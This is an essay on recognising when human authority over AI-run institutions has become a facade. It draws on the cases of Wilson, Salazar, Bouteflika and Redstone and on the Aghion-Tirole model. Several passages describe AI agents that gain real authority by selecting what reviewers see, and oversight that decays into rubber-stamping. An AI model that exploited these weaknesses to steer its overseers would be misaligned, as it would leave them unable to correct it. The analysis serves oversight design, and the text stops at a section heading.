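# Detecting when human authority over an AI-run institution has become a facade

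## Formal authority, real authority and what makes a facade

Institutions act through people who have the right to decide for them. A president signs laws, a company director approves contracts, and an official grants or refuses benefits. Others usually prepare what these office-holders sign, and in a growing number of organisations AI systems now do most of that work and carry out the result. Human authority over such an institution has become a facade when the office-holder no longer affects the decisions and the people who rely on the signature do not know it. Before AI, rulers too ill to govern stayed in office while relatives, doctors or ministers ruled in their names. Outsiders often found out late, because a signature looks much the same whoever made the decision.

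A small approval from 2026 shows the difficulty. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm fired at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service, because replies from one of its AI models were stalling midway. An AI agent (a system that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) investigated, and within 13 minutes and 35 seconds it had posted a diagnosis, ruled out the competing explanations and recommended a next step. The engineer on call typed one sentence, something like "file the escalation". *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), the team's own account, says the engineer's real contribution was to read the agent's brief, weigh the judgement call in it and decide.

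We cannot tell from the typed sentence alone whether the engineer made the decision. The engineer did, however short the sentence, if they could have opened the logs, recognised a wrong diagnosis, thought of a cause the agent had missed, and held back the escalation without a colleague filing it anyway. If none of that was possible, the agent decided and the engineer released the result. Somarouthu adds that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, which limits the damage it can do directly. The agent can still influence the engineer, because an agent that reads everything and writes the summary also selects what the engineer will see.

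### Who may decide, and who does

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, while real authority is effective control over what is decided. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built a well-known model on this distinction in 1997. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, applies it to AI. A system may have technical access beyond its authorisation, or it may influence the person who holds the decision rights, and a list of its permissions would not reveal either.

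A gap between formal and real authority is common and often harmless. The important questions are whether the office-holder still affects outcomes and what outsiders believe about that influence.

Open delegation is the most common case. An office-holder hands over a class of decisions, says so, and can take them back. Much programming now works this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent and found that people typically made most of the planning decisions (what to do), while the AI, Claude, made most of the execution decisions (how to do it). A manager who tells clients that the work is divided this way isn't concealing anything.

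An acknowledged figurehead has given up more. In *The English Constitution* (1867), the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot divided the British constitution into "dignified" parts, such as the Queen, which win the public's reverence, and "efficient" parts, such as the cabinet, which do the governing. Constitutional monarchs today sign bills they had no hand in shaping, and schoolbooks explain this openly. But Bagehot wrote that the crown also served as a disguise, which let the real rulers change without inattentive people noticing. So an office that informed people recognize as a figurehead can be close to a facade for people who pay less attention.

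Honest reliance on good advice is harder to classify. A minister who accepts her chief scientist's recommendation 99 times in 100 keeps her real authority if she would have caught and refused a bad one. An official who no longer looks at the recommendations will produce an almost identical record. The two would respond differently to bad advice, but a record of approving good advice contains no evidence of how either would respond.

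An institution's human authority is a facade when the institution still presents an office-holder's formal authority to outsiders, the office-holder no longer affects its decisions, and nobody tells the people who rely on that authority. A facade can arise without anyone planning it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes "fictional human oversight", which preserves the appearance of human control while actual control weakens. It attributes this to organisational pressure, under which people and AI systems adapt to each other until review becomes confirmation. Disclosure ends the deception but does not restore the authority. If an agency announced that its officials no longer examine the files, they would become acknowledged figureheads, and the agency's decisions would stay the same.

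Institutions have a reason not to announce that an AI system holds real authority. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems already act as de facto centres of power, while administrative law's standards on delegation, reason-giving and judicial review remain tied to human officials. As long as that is so, an institution benefits from having an official it can present as the decision-maker.

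### Four conditions for real authority

An office-holder has real authority over a decision when they are informed about it, understand the matter, can judge it independently, and can make a refusal hold.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives an overlapping list: information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse or stop an action. The four conditions here leave out time because a lack of it does harm by weakening the others. A hurried reviewer reads less, understands less of what she reads, and relies more on the recommendation. Independence is a separate condition because a person may have the facts, the training and the power to say no, and still see the case only as the system framed it.

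Influence alone is too weak a standard. A confused ruler who rejected a random third of the proposals put to him would change many outcomes without governing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "tracking" to mean that the system's behaviour responds to the human's reasons, which is missing in this case. The four conditions describe what a person needs to have reasons worth responding to, and for those reasons to affect what the system does.

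Any one of the conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, a finance director with long experience, independent judgement and an undisputed veto might approve a purchase she would otherwise have refused because the summary she received left out a pending lawsuit. In real cases, several conditions tend to fail together. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on how outsiders might detect a loss of control over AI, cites 2024 reports about AI-assisted targeting in war. According to those reports, officers approved the system's output in as little as twenty seconds, looking mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, and neither examined nor understood how the system classified people. The officers still had the right to refuse, but they lacked information, understanding and independent judgement.

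An office-holder may lack only understanding, with access to the whole record but no ability to follow it. This can happen even to experts as their work changes. In Anthropic's research on its own engineers, some worried that they were losing deeper technical competence or becoming less able to supervise Claude's output effectively. These worries don't measure lost skill, but they come from people whose job includes supervising that output.

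Loss of independence is the hardest failure to see, often even for the office-holder. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a person can remain responsible for the final decision while the system redistributes attention and confidence in ways that shape the judgement itself. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) give the example of a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. She can override its priorities and change its alarm thresholds. But after long use, the system's predictions have shaped her own sense of which patients are in danger, and she relies on that sense even when she overrules an alert. Their test is whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by independent means.

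A lot of good practice would fail a strict reading of the test. Baum and Laux also describe a surgeon who can see tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display, and nobody would want her to operate without it for the sake of independence. They require only that an overseer be able to assess the system in a way that is at least partly independent of it. For most offices, that means having some way to check the facts without relying on the system under review.

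An official can be well informed and still have no real power to refuse, because saying no makes no difference. For example, the system might resubmit the file and a colleague on the next shift approve it, or each refusal might count against a target for cases closed per hour until the official stops refusing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore includes the oversight principle that overriding the system should not harm the official's career.

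### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of human control over AI often distinguish a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. It rates in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest of the three, and finds that when the volume of decisions is heavy, the human starts rubber-stamping them, which means approving them without an examination that could have led to refusal.

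The metaphor of a human "in the loop" causes some of the confusion. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace it to remote-controlled machines, where sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back. In everyday speech, keeping colleagues in the loop only means keeping them informed. A company can therefore say that a human is in the loop when it means that someone receives the output, and let customers imagine that someone controls it. Wilson and colleagues call this practice humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing.

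Baum and Laux define being "in the loop" and "on the loop" by a person's causal role in decisions. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if it produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or change them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. The two can be close in practice. A computer that acts only after a human approves has a gate, while one that gives the human a short time to object before it acts has a switch, and an older scale of automation levels lists these as neighbouring steps. A mandatory sign-off, the recorded approval that makes a decision official, is always a gate, even when it has become routine.

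A person can be a necessary step in a process without overseeing it. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to consciously monitor operations and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging any of them, is a human in the loop but not an overseer under this definition. An inspector who approves nothing, but watches the same system with the knowledge and power to halt it, may protect people better. One person can hold both roles but loses some critical distance by overseeing a process they take part in.

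As long as nobody else can open a gate, its holder has power automatically, because the process stops if he or she does nothing. If aides hold the signature stamp, or if a file counts as approved after 48 hours of silence, the office-holder is a necessary step only on paper.

Timing also matters for the switch, because an overseer on the loop may be able to stop a decision before it takes effect, or may only review logs afterwards and correct later decisions. Baum and Laux also count it as oversight when a person sets limits in advance and can revise them. For example, a driver cannot intervene in the fraction of a second an automatic emergency brake needs to act, but can adjust its sensitivity.

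### How much work institutions now hand to AI

The most detailed figures come from inside the AI industry. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company tracks the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) dates the post to September 17, 2026. Claude led about 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report on the post, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise, one level below full autonomy. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous.

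Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude assigned the level of automation. The 26% is therefore an AI system's estimate of its own share. METR, an independent evaluator, had unusual access to the company that autumn, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI sped up the work mainly by helping researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page lists a November 2026 test of six leading models on the research group's own work tasks, in which none met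 the group's standard for an employee.

There is less evidence from outside the industry. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) draws on interviews with practitioners in fields including energy and defence. They agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the default today, and many expected a move to humans on the loop. One interviewee from the energy industry supported human approval for now and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. In the defence case, national law rules out that move, however capable the technology, because it requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. The interviews show which way practice is heading but give no figure for the share of work that could be compared with Anthropic's 26%.

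### What sick leaders can and cannot show

Cases of incapacitated rulers are useful here because historians have since been able to study the archives. Woodrow Wilson, for example, remained president of the United States for about seventeen months after a severe stroke in 1919. Such cases show how real authority moves while formal authority stays in place. Real authority tends to pass to whoever controls which papers and visitors reach the ruler and how questions are worded. These cases also show what kept outsiders from noticing.

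AI oversight already has something similar to a household choosing which papers reach a bedridden president. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week for a closer look, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. People at Anthropic designed that filter and can change it, so it is not evidence of a facade. But in any given week, what the reviewers know about the agents depends largely on how the filter ranks the records.

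The comparison with a sick leader is weakest on the office-holder's own condition. A sick leader has lost abilities, and a doctor can confirm it. The person who approves an AI's work is usually healthy and competent, so a doctor would find nothing wrong. The problem is that they face more decisions than anyone could examine, on matters that may be beyond any one person's expertise. A healthy successor can take up a sick leader's powers, but a new reviewer would face the same queue with the same few seconds for each case.

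## Leaders who stayed in office while others governed

A ruler who is too ill to govern can rarely hide it without help from the people nearest to him, who usually have their own reasons to give it. *When Illness Strikes the Leader* (Post and Robins, 1995) describes a "captive king" and his "captive court". The king relies on his advisers to hide his condition, and they keep their positions only as long as he keeps his. Post and Robins find this mutual dependence in closed societies that have no clear way of choosing a successor, but they argue that aides can hide a leader's disability in any political system.

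### Why illness threatens a leader's hold on power

The leader's own reason for secrecy is that supporters tend to desert a dying ruler. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, set out the logic in a simple model. A ruler stays in power by rewarding a group of essential supporters, of size W, who come from a larger pool of eligible people, of size S. Under a healthy and well-established ruler, members of the group can expect to keep their places. A new ruler would reshuffle it, and each member would then keep a place with a probability of only W/S. If the present ruler has a probability h of living to the next period, a loyal supporter's chance of future rewards is:

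h + (1 − h) × W/S

Suppose a ruler depends on 10 people from a pool of 100, so W/S is 0.1. If he is certain to live, a loyal supporter's chance of keeping a place among the 10 is 1. It falls to 0.55 if the ruler has an even chance of surviving, and to 0.19 if he has one chance in ten, which is hardly better than the 0.1 a rival could offer. Supporters who know about the illness then have little to gain from loyalty, so the ruler does best to hide it from them.

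The historical data fit this account. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied 1,473 leaders and estimated the risk that domestic opponents would remove them. In the year a leader would die of a chronic illness such as cancer, that risk was nearly four times as high as for a healthy leader. It was about 2.5 times as high before other natural deaths, which supporters were less likely to foresee. The evidence is indirect because they inferred leaders' health from obituaries and could not observe who knew about it at the time.

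Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also tested whether sick leaders fall because they govern badly. If so, economic growth should have slowed as a chronically ill leader neared death, but on average it rose. They think ailing leaders spend more to hold on to their supporters. Whatever the reason, an outsider who watched only the country's economic growth would not have noticed that its leader was in failing health.

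Secrecy about a leader's illness can also serve the people around the leader. *Taking the Pulse of World Leaders*, a 2016 analysis by the risk-intelligence company RANE, points out that secrecy gives a government time to prepare a succession. Visible illness can make the officials who carry out a strongman's orders doubt him.

### Woodrow Wilson, 1919 to 1921

President Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke on October 2, 1919, after an exhausting speaking tour in support of the League of Nations. The neurologist Francis Dercum examined him that afternoon and recorded that his left arm and leg were completely paralyzed, but that he was conscious and his answers, though a little slow, were always to the point (*Dr. Dercum's Memoranda*, 1919). By October 18 Wilson was making a pun about his "abominable" muscles, although he still tired very quickly. A urinary infection nearly killed him that autumn.

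Wilson was never again able to do the job fully. President Profiles' *The end of the Wilson administration* reports that he could sit up or concentrate only for short periods, and that he had severe changes of mood and some paranoia. His biographer John Milton Cooper, in an interview for Statecraft's *How to Hide the President's Condition*, adds that Wilson became very unwilling to compromise. A neurologist whom Cooper consulted blamed much of this on solitude, which doctors then prescribed for stroke patients. The isolation that helped to hide Wilson's illness may therefore have made its effects worse.

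For weeks after his stroke, hardly anyone saw President Wilson except his medical attendants, his wife Edith and his daughters. Edith took important state papers into the bedroom, read them to him and wrote his instructions in the margins. She put other matters aside because she did not want to upset him. His doctor, Cary Grayson, and his secretary, Joseph Tumulty, helped her manage the arrangement. The White House told the public that Wilson had "nervous exhaustion" and never used the word "stroke".

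Accounts differ on who chose that policy. Dercum wrote that Grayson "thought it wise to issue general statements only". According to President Profiles, Grayson and Dercum had planned to disclose everything in mid-October, but Edith vetoed the plan. Both accounts could be true, since Dercum may have had reasons to leave Edith's veto out of a medical memorandum.

After his stroke, Wilson did not know or would not accept much of what was happening. In November 1919 the Democrats' leader in the Senate, Gilbert Hitchcock, got in to see him and warned that the peace treaty would fail unless Wilson accepted reservations to it. Wilson would not believe him. The following April, at his first cabinet meeting since the stroke, Wilson told Attorney General Mitchell Palmer not to "let this country see red". Palmer had already led mass raids on suspected communists, and Cooper told Statecraft that Wilson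 did not know about them.

#### The senators' visit

In December 1919, the Senate tried to find out for itself whether Wilson was still governing. Albert Fall, a Republican senator from New Mexico, had shouted on the Senate floor that "Mrs. Wilson is president". The Foreign Relations Committee sent him with Hitchcock to ask Wilson about an American consular agent held by the Mexican authorities, but everyone understood that the real purpose was to inspect the president. Fall expected the White House to stall, but Tumulty offered him an appointment that same afternoon.

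The staff rehearsed in the few hours they had. Smithsonian magazine's *How Edith Wilson Kept Herself—and Her Husband—in the White House*, an extract from Rebecca Boggs Roberts's biography of Edith, describes the preparations. Edith covered Wilson's paralysed side with a blanket, Tumulty put the Senate's report on Mexico within reach of Wilson's good hand, and Grayson arranged the chairs to limit what the senators could see. When Fall asked whether Wilson had seen the report, Wilson picked it up and waved it. Cooper says Wilson had not read the papers on the table.

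The visit lasted about 45 minutes and succeeded completely. Fall told reporters that Wilson seemed "in excellent trim, both mentally and physically", and even said he could use his left side. *President Wilson, Mind Alert, Jokes With Hitchcock and Fall* (Fox, 1919), a newspaper report, ran under a headline saying the mystery of the sick room was over.

Witnesses later disagreed about the lighting. Roberts relies on the White House usher Ike Hoover, who recalled that the bed lay in shadow. The doctor, Grayson (1919), wrote in his notes, *Fall and Hitchcock Interview with the President on the Peace Treaty*, that Wilson ordered every electric light turned on and that the senators marvelled at his grasp of the Mexican problem. Grayson had helped stage the visit and was defending himself against the charge that he led a cover-up, so his version needs some caution.

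Even with better lighting, the inspection would not have shown whether Wilson was governing. Fall had come to find out whether he was paralysed or incoherent, and on a good day Wilson could hold a lively conversation. To test whether he was governing, the senators could have asked him which papers he had seen that month, or what his cabinet had been doing since October, and compared his answers with the departments' records. They also let the people they suspected choose the room, the seating and the props.

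#### Lansing's cabinet meetings

Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, had responded to Wilson's absence much earlier, calling the cabinet together four days after the stroke. Conner explains in *How Woodrow Wilson's Hidden Illness Left America with no President* that the cabinet historically did not convene without the president's approval. Its members went on meeting for months.

Wilson challenged Lansing in February 1920, and newspapers printed their letters, including The Oregon Statesman in *Lansing Quits Post* (1920). Wilson wrote that only the president had the right to summon the heads of departments. Lansing replied that the White House had "denied" them "communication" with Wilson, and that they had met to deal with matters that could not wait. Wilson answered that the cabinet could take no action without him, so it had gained nothing by not waiting. He was right about his formal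 authority, but that did not help officials who had urgent business and no way to reach him.

In another complaint, Wilson wrote that Lansing kept drawing up actions and merely asking for approval "when it was impossible for me to form an independent judgment". Lansing denied this and said that a secretary of state is supposed to recommend a course and give his reasons. Wilson's complaint describes exactly how a person can still have the right to approve decisions after losing the ability to judge them. He blamed Lansing for this while his own household was keeping the two men apart. Lansing noted in his last letter that he had not seen the president once during the illness.

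Wilson accepted Lansing's resignation on February 13. The Spectator (1920), reporting from London, judged that American opinion was mostly on Lansing's side. Cooper thinks Lansing had been disloyal and deserved to go, but that Wilson's stated reasons were weak and reflected badly on Wilson. By then the public had learned of the stroke, because a specialist who had treated Wilson mentioned it casually in early February.

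#### Why nobody replaced him

The Constitution provided for a president's "inability" but did not specify who should establish it. *When a secret president ran the country* (Markel, 2015) reports that Vice President Thomas Marshall would take over only if Congress passed a resolution and Edith and Grayson certified the inability in writing. Marshall was trying to avoid a coup, and Cooper considers his restraint honourable. But his conditions gave the people hiding the illness a veto over any official finding of it.

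Wilson himself had doubts about staying in office. President Profiles reports that Grayson persuaded him to resign in January 1920 but that Edith stopped it. In April, Wilson told Grayson that he ought to hand over to the vice president if he was "only half-efficient". *Cary T. Grayson Diary* (Grayson, 1920) records that this time the doctor reassured him that he was doing more than he realised and was running his office "by correspondence". Grayson suggested a cabinet meeting to restore Wilson's confidence, and it took place the next day. After an hour Grayson came in to end it, as planned, but Wilson shook his head. He did the same fifteen minutes later and gave way only when Grayson returned with Edith.

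A few months later Wilson wanted to run for a third term. His doctor, Grayson, rode to the station with Senator Carter Glass, who was leaving for the Democratic convention, and told him that the president was in "absolutely no condition" to run. Within the previous three months, Grayson had encouraged Wilson to stay in office. Wilson remained president until his term ended in March 1921.

#### How much did Edith Wilson decide?

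Historians disagree about how much power Edith Wilson held. Markel writes that she was "essentially, the nation's chief executive" until her husband left office. President Profiles dismisses this as a myth and maintains that power fell to Tumulty and the department heads, while Edith cared only about her husband's health. In the Star Tribune's *Wilson's stroke shows stakes of secrets about presidential health*, the historian Patricia O'Toole similarly describes Tumulty and the cabinet running a "holding pattern" presidency. Cooper calls Wilson's own authority "intermittent". Wilson made decisions only on matters that reached him, and some of those decisions were bad.

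Edith denied that she had ever settled a public matter herself. In her 1938 memoir, which Markel quotes, she claimed she had decided only which matters were important and when her husband should hear of them. Much of the dispute is about whether that counts as governing. If she held a paper back, a department head settled the matter or nobody did, so she affected the outcome even when she had no outcome in mind. The papers she held back are also the hardest part of her influence to trace, because they have no presidential instruction in the margin.

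Wilson's late presidency was only partly a facade. He himself dismissed Lansing and refused to compromise on the treaty, which the Senate rejected twice. But he had no effect on matters that never reached him, such as Palmer's raids. The public assumed that a president was supervising the raids, so his authority over them was a facade.

### António Salazar, 1968 to 1970

In Portugal, the leader was deceived rather than the public. António Salazar had ruled as prime minister since 1932. According to the US State Department Office of the Historian's *456. Editorial Note*, surgeons operated on his brain on September 6, 1968, he fell into a coma on September 16, and on September 26 the president announced that he would not recover and appointed Marcello Caetano in his place.

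Salazar then regained consciousness, and nobody told him that he had lost his office. Time's *Portugal Shades of Salazar*, from October 1969, reported that he still called cabinet meetings and that his old ministers came, including some who were no longer in the cabinet. The Independent's *Fake news* recounts a much later book's claim that a newspaper editor produced a special edition for him every night, with all mention of Caetano removed. This story is less certain than that of the meetings, which Time reported while Salazar was alive. The pretence lasted until he died in 1970.

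Salazar's visitors controlled what he knew, but they did not govern through him. Caetano issued the real decisions openly, and the Portuguese knew he was their prime minister. Nobody outside the sickroom relied on Salazar's authority, so this was not a facade in the sense used here. But the case shows that an office-holder's sincere belief that he is in charge is weak evidence that he is. Salazar chaired meetings and gave his views to ministers, much as he had done for decades. He could have discovered the truth only by checking whether anyone outside the room carried out one of his instructions. Officials who approve or reject an AI system's proposals on a screen have the same problem if they never see what happens afterwards.

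### Abdelaziz Bouteflika, 2013 to 2019

Abdelaziz Bouteflika, president of Algeria from 1999, had a severe stroke in spring 2013. The Italian newspaper il manifesto reported that he spent nearly three months in France for treatment and came home in a wheelchair. He won a fourth term in April 2014 after appearing only once in the campaign, according to AFP's *Bouteflika in full control of running Algeria* (2015). After that, television showed him mainly with visiting foreign dignitaries, speaking in a faint voice. At official ceremonies a framed portrait often stood in for him, and his office released letters and decrees in his name.

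Algerians could therefore see that he was ill, but they could not tell who was making the decisions. Many suspected his younger brother Saïd, who worked as his adviser and controlled much of the access to him.

In November 2015, 19 public figures asked to meet Algeria's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika. They included Khalida Toumi, a former culture minister, and Zohra Drif, a senator who had fought in the war of independence. Il manifesto counted all but one of the 19 among Bouteflika's loyalists. *Is Algeria losing its head?* (Spencer, 2015) reports that they made their letter to him public because they feared it would never reach him. Some of the older signatories feared he was effectively a captive in the presidential palace, unaware of what others decided in his name. *Ruling in name only* (Menas Associates, 2015) reports that the group believed many recent decisions could not have been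 his. "I doubt that certain decisions were his initiative," said Toumi, who had served in his governments for twelve years.

Their request was a better test than Fall's visit to Wilson. The 19 knew how Bouteflika thought and could ask him about particular decisions. He might have explained why he had made those decisions. If he had never heard of them, a rehearsed greeting and a document on the bedside table would not have hidden that.

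The test never took place. Prime Minister Abdelmalek Sellal replied on state television that the president was supervising his programme "on a daily basis and step by step". A prime minister would have given that answer whether or not it was true, since he owed his post to either Bouteflika or the people acting for him. Four of the 19 reportedly withdrew their names under heavy pressure, according to the Oasis Center, a research foundation. The Independent later reported that the rest were still demanding an audience.

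The refusal to meet the 19 does not prove that Bouteflika was a captive, since a healthy president might also decline to see people who had embarrassed him in public. But these were old friends with a serious worry, and he could have ended the speculation by talking with them for an hour. The longer the palace kept them out, the harder it became to explain the refusal as pride. RANE said only that it was possible the inner circle was using him as a prop. That caution still seems right, because nobody has published records like those historians have for Wilson.

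In February 2019, Bouteflika's office announced that he would run for a fifth term. According to OFPRA, the French refugee agency, the announcement set off peaceful mass protests on a scale unprecedented in the country. The army chief, a longtime ally, then publicly called on the constitutional bodies to find the president unfit, and Bouteflika resigned in April. He fell when the people whose support he needed stopped protecting him, much as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith would expect. Algerians had been suspicious about his health for years, and his fall did not result from new evidence about it.

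### Sumner Redstone and Viacom, 2015 to 2016

Companies can have the same problem, and one American case reached the courts. Sumner Redstone controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS through a family business, National Amusements, which held about 80% of the votes in each. By 2015 he was 92, had a feeding tube and spoke so indistinctly that few people could understand him. Directors and investors relied on the people around him to interpret his wishes.

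In October 2015, Manuela Herzer, a former companion of Sumner Redstone, had to move out of his house. She also lost the legal authority to make medical decisions for him if he became unable to make them. That role went to Philippe Dauman, Viacom's chief executive. Herzer sued in Los Angeles, arguing that Redstone had not been mentally capable of making the change and that others had steered him into it. Dauman told the court that he had found Redstone engaged and attentive.

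Her claim combined two legal ideas, capacity and undue influence. Capacity is the ability to understand and make a particular decision. Undue influence means that someone else has overridden a person's will, which can happen even to a person who has capacity. A weak mind makes undue influence easier, so lawsuits often raise both.

Redstone gave up the chairmanship of both companies in February 2016, days after a psychiatrist working for Herzer's side had examined him. In May he gave recorded testimony, with an interpreter to make out his speech. He failed to answer some simple questions, but he made it clear, with obscenities, that he wanted his daughter Shari in charge of his care, not Herzer. The judge dismissed the case within days. Redstone had shown that he could choose who should look after him, but the court did not have to decide the harder question of whether he could also judge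 a media company's strategy.

Later that month, Redstone's representatives announced that he had removed Dauman and another old ally, George Abrams, from the board of National Amusements and from the trust that would control his votes after his death or incapacity. The two men sued in Massachusetts, arguing that Redstone lacked capacity and that Shari was manipulating him, which she denied. Dauman had vouched for Redstone six months earlier. Redstone's condition may have worsened since then, but Dauman's interests had also reversed, and an outsider had no easy way to tell which explained his change of position.

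The parties settled in August 2016. Dauman left Viacom with a large payment, and no court ruled on whether Redstone himself had decided to remove him. Judges could order examinations and take sworn testimony, which Fall and the 19 Algerians could not, but the lawsuits resolved only the question of Redstone's care.

### Patterns in the cases and gaps in the record

In each case, the people who knew most about the leader's condition had something to lose by describing it truthfully. Grayson and Dauman each called a leader fit and later called him unfit, and each judgement suited the speaker's aims at the time. Statements from an inner circle are therefore weak evidence, whether they call the leader fit or unfit. They are more useful when they go against the speaker's own interest, as Toumi's did when she questioned a president she had served.

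None of the four men was completely helpless. Wilson could joke with a senator, Salazar could chair a meeting, Bouteflika could receive a foreign guest and Redstone could express a strong dislike. These abilities made concealment possible because outsiders who saw a man do the visible part of his job tended to assume he was also doing the rest.

Most of the challenges came from insiders who had lost access. Lansing could not see Wilson, Bouteflika's old friends could no longer reach him, and Herzer and Dauman both went to court after Redstone's circle had pushed them out. These cases may suggest that such arrangements usually come to light because someone close to the leader falls out with the rest of the inner circle.

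But that conclusion may reflect how we learn of the cases. If an inner circle stays united until the leader dies or retires, no friend publishes a letter and nobody files a lawsuit. Historians then find an ordinary leader who grew quieter towards the end. Large datasets have the same weakness. Of the 1,048 leaders in their data who died within ten years of leaving office, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith could classify 111 only as dying of "natural causes". Some of those 111 may have been seriously ill while in power.

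These cases show that concealment can last for months or years in a democracy, a dictatorship or a listed company, but not how often it succeeds, because the most successful concealments are never discovered. The known cases therefore probably make concealment look clumsier and shorter-lived than it is. Observers can also suspect concealment where there is none, since rivals sometimes accuse a healthy leader of being someone's puppet, and a leader who simply dislikes visitors can look like a prisoner.

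## How control passes to whoever prepares the decision

Woodrow Wilson lost much of his real authority because he was ill. A healthy, capable office-holder can also lose hers, without a coup or even a dishonest subordinate, if someone else prepares her decisions and she has no time to examine them. She can still refuse any proposal, but she rarely has grounds to, because whoever wrote it knows more about the case than she does.

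### A boss who knows less than her subordinate

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this situation mathematically. A boss and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, or none. The projects all look alike at first, and at least one would do serious harm, so a person who knows nothing about them does better to choose none than to guess. Both can investigate, which takes effort. The boss has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e.

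The boss has the final say. When she knows the facts, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommends. When only the subordinate knows them, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because on average it is better for her than no project. When neither knows, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority over a share of decisions equal to:

(1 − E) × e

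Suppose the boss is an official and the subordinate is an AI system. The official understands 5% of her cases well enough to judge them herself (E = 0.05), and the system works out 99% of them (e = 0.99). The system then decides 0.95 × 0.99 of the cases, or about 94%. The official decides 5%, and no action is taken on the remaining 1% or so. This happens without her breaking any rule or the system taking anything from her. In the model, approving what she has not understood is her best choice, because refusing it would on average leave her worse off.

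How much she loses depends on whether the two sides want the same things. Aghion and Tirole measure this with a number, α, which in the simplest version of the model is the probability that both would prefer the same project. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, the boss can expect this share of the best possible result:

E + (1 − E) × e × α

With the figures above, she gets about 90% of the best result if α is 0.9, and only 52% if α is 0.5. The system decides 94% of the cases either way. An official can therefore lose nearly all her real authority and still get nearly everything she wanted. The model takes α as known, but a real official has to find out how well the system's recommendations match her own aims, and she learns this mainly from the cases she checks herself. If she checks 5% of them, she may be slow to notice that α has fallen.

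A better system also gives her less reason to check. In the model, the boss's gain from a slightly higher chance of knowing the facts is proportional to 1 − αe. If α is 0.9, this is 0.55 when the subordinate learns the facts half the time and 0.11 when he learns them 99% of the time. So it is sensible for an official to check an excellent system less often than a mediocre one, given its record, but this makes her less likely to be checking when the excellent system makes a rare and serious mistake.

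The formula can overstate how much control the boss loses. A subordinate who knows which projects his boss would reject may never propose them, so the boss influences decisions she never overrules. For this reason, Aghion and Tirole warn against measuring real authority only by counting refusals. An ignorant boss also has some power, because she can withhold her signature until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful projects, provided she can verify that evidence.

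### More decisions in the same day

An official who works an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each decision if she makes 10, and about 29 seconds if she makes 1,000. To see how this affects E, suppose a proper check takes 30 minutes, and she checks as many cases as she can and approves the rest unread. She can check at most 16 cases a day, however many arrive.

| Decisions a day | Time available for each | Share she can check (E) | Share the system decides if e = 0.99 |
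|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 minutes | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 16% | 83% |
| 320 | 90 seconds | 5% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 29 seconds | 1.6% | 97% |

The 30 minutes is an assumption, and a simple case might need two minutes. Whatever the figure, once there are more cases than the official can check, the share she checks shrinks as cases are added. Spreading her time evenly would be worse, because with 100 cases she would give each one less than five minutes and, if a proper check takes 30, would not check any of them properly.

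Managers faced this problem long before AI. Management researchers call the number of subordinates one person can supervise the span of control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and calls it crucial to establish how many of them an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Experiments on people who review AI work give some idea of how large E is in practice.

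Aghion and Tirole found a reason for a company to overload its managers on purpose. Subordinates who expect the boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects, and a boss with too many subordinates cannot interfere much. In their model, the best-run organisation therefore always gives its managers more people than they can supervise well. This reasoning hardly applies to AI, because an AI system does not reduce its effort when an official overrules it. An agency that overloads its reviewers therefore gets faster processing but no extra initiative in return for the control it gives up.

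Deadlines also reduce checking. In another version of the model, the boss can investigate only after a proposal arrives, and she loses profit while she delays. The sooner the product will become obsolete, the sooner she stops investigating and approves. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves at once. A subordinate with a proposal she would dislike may therefore gain by submitting it late, although a wary boss might treat the lateness as a warning. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside examiners on a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they become involved only once it is finished.

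### Three kinds of influence at the Chinese court

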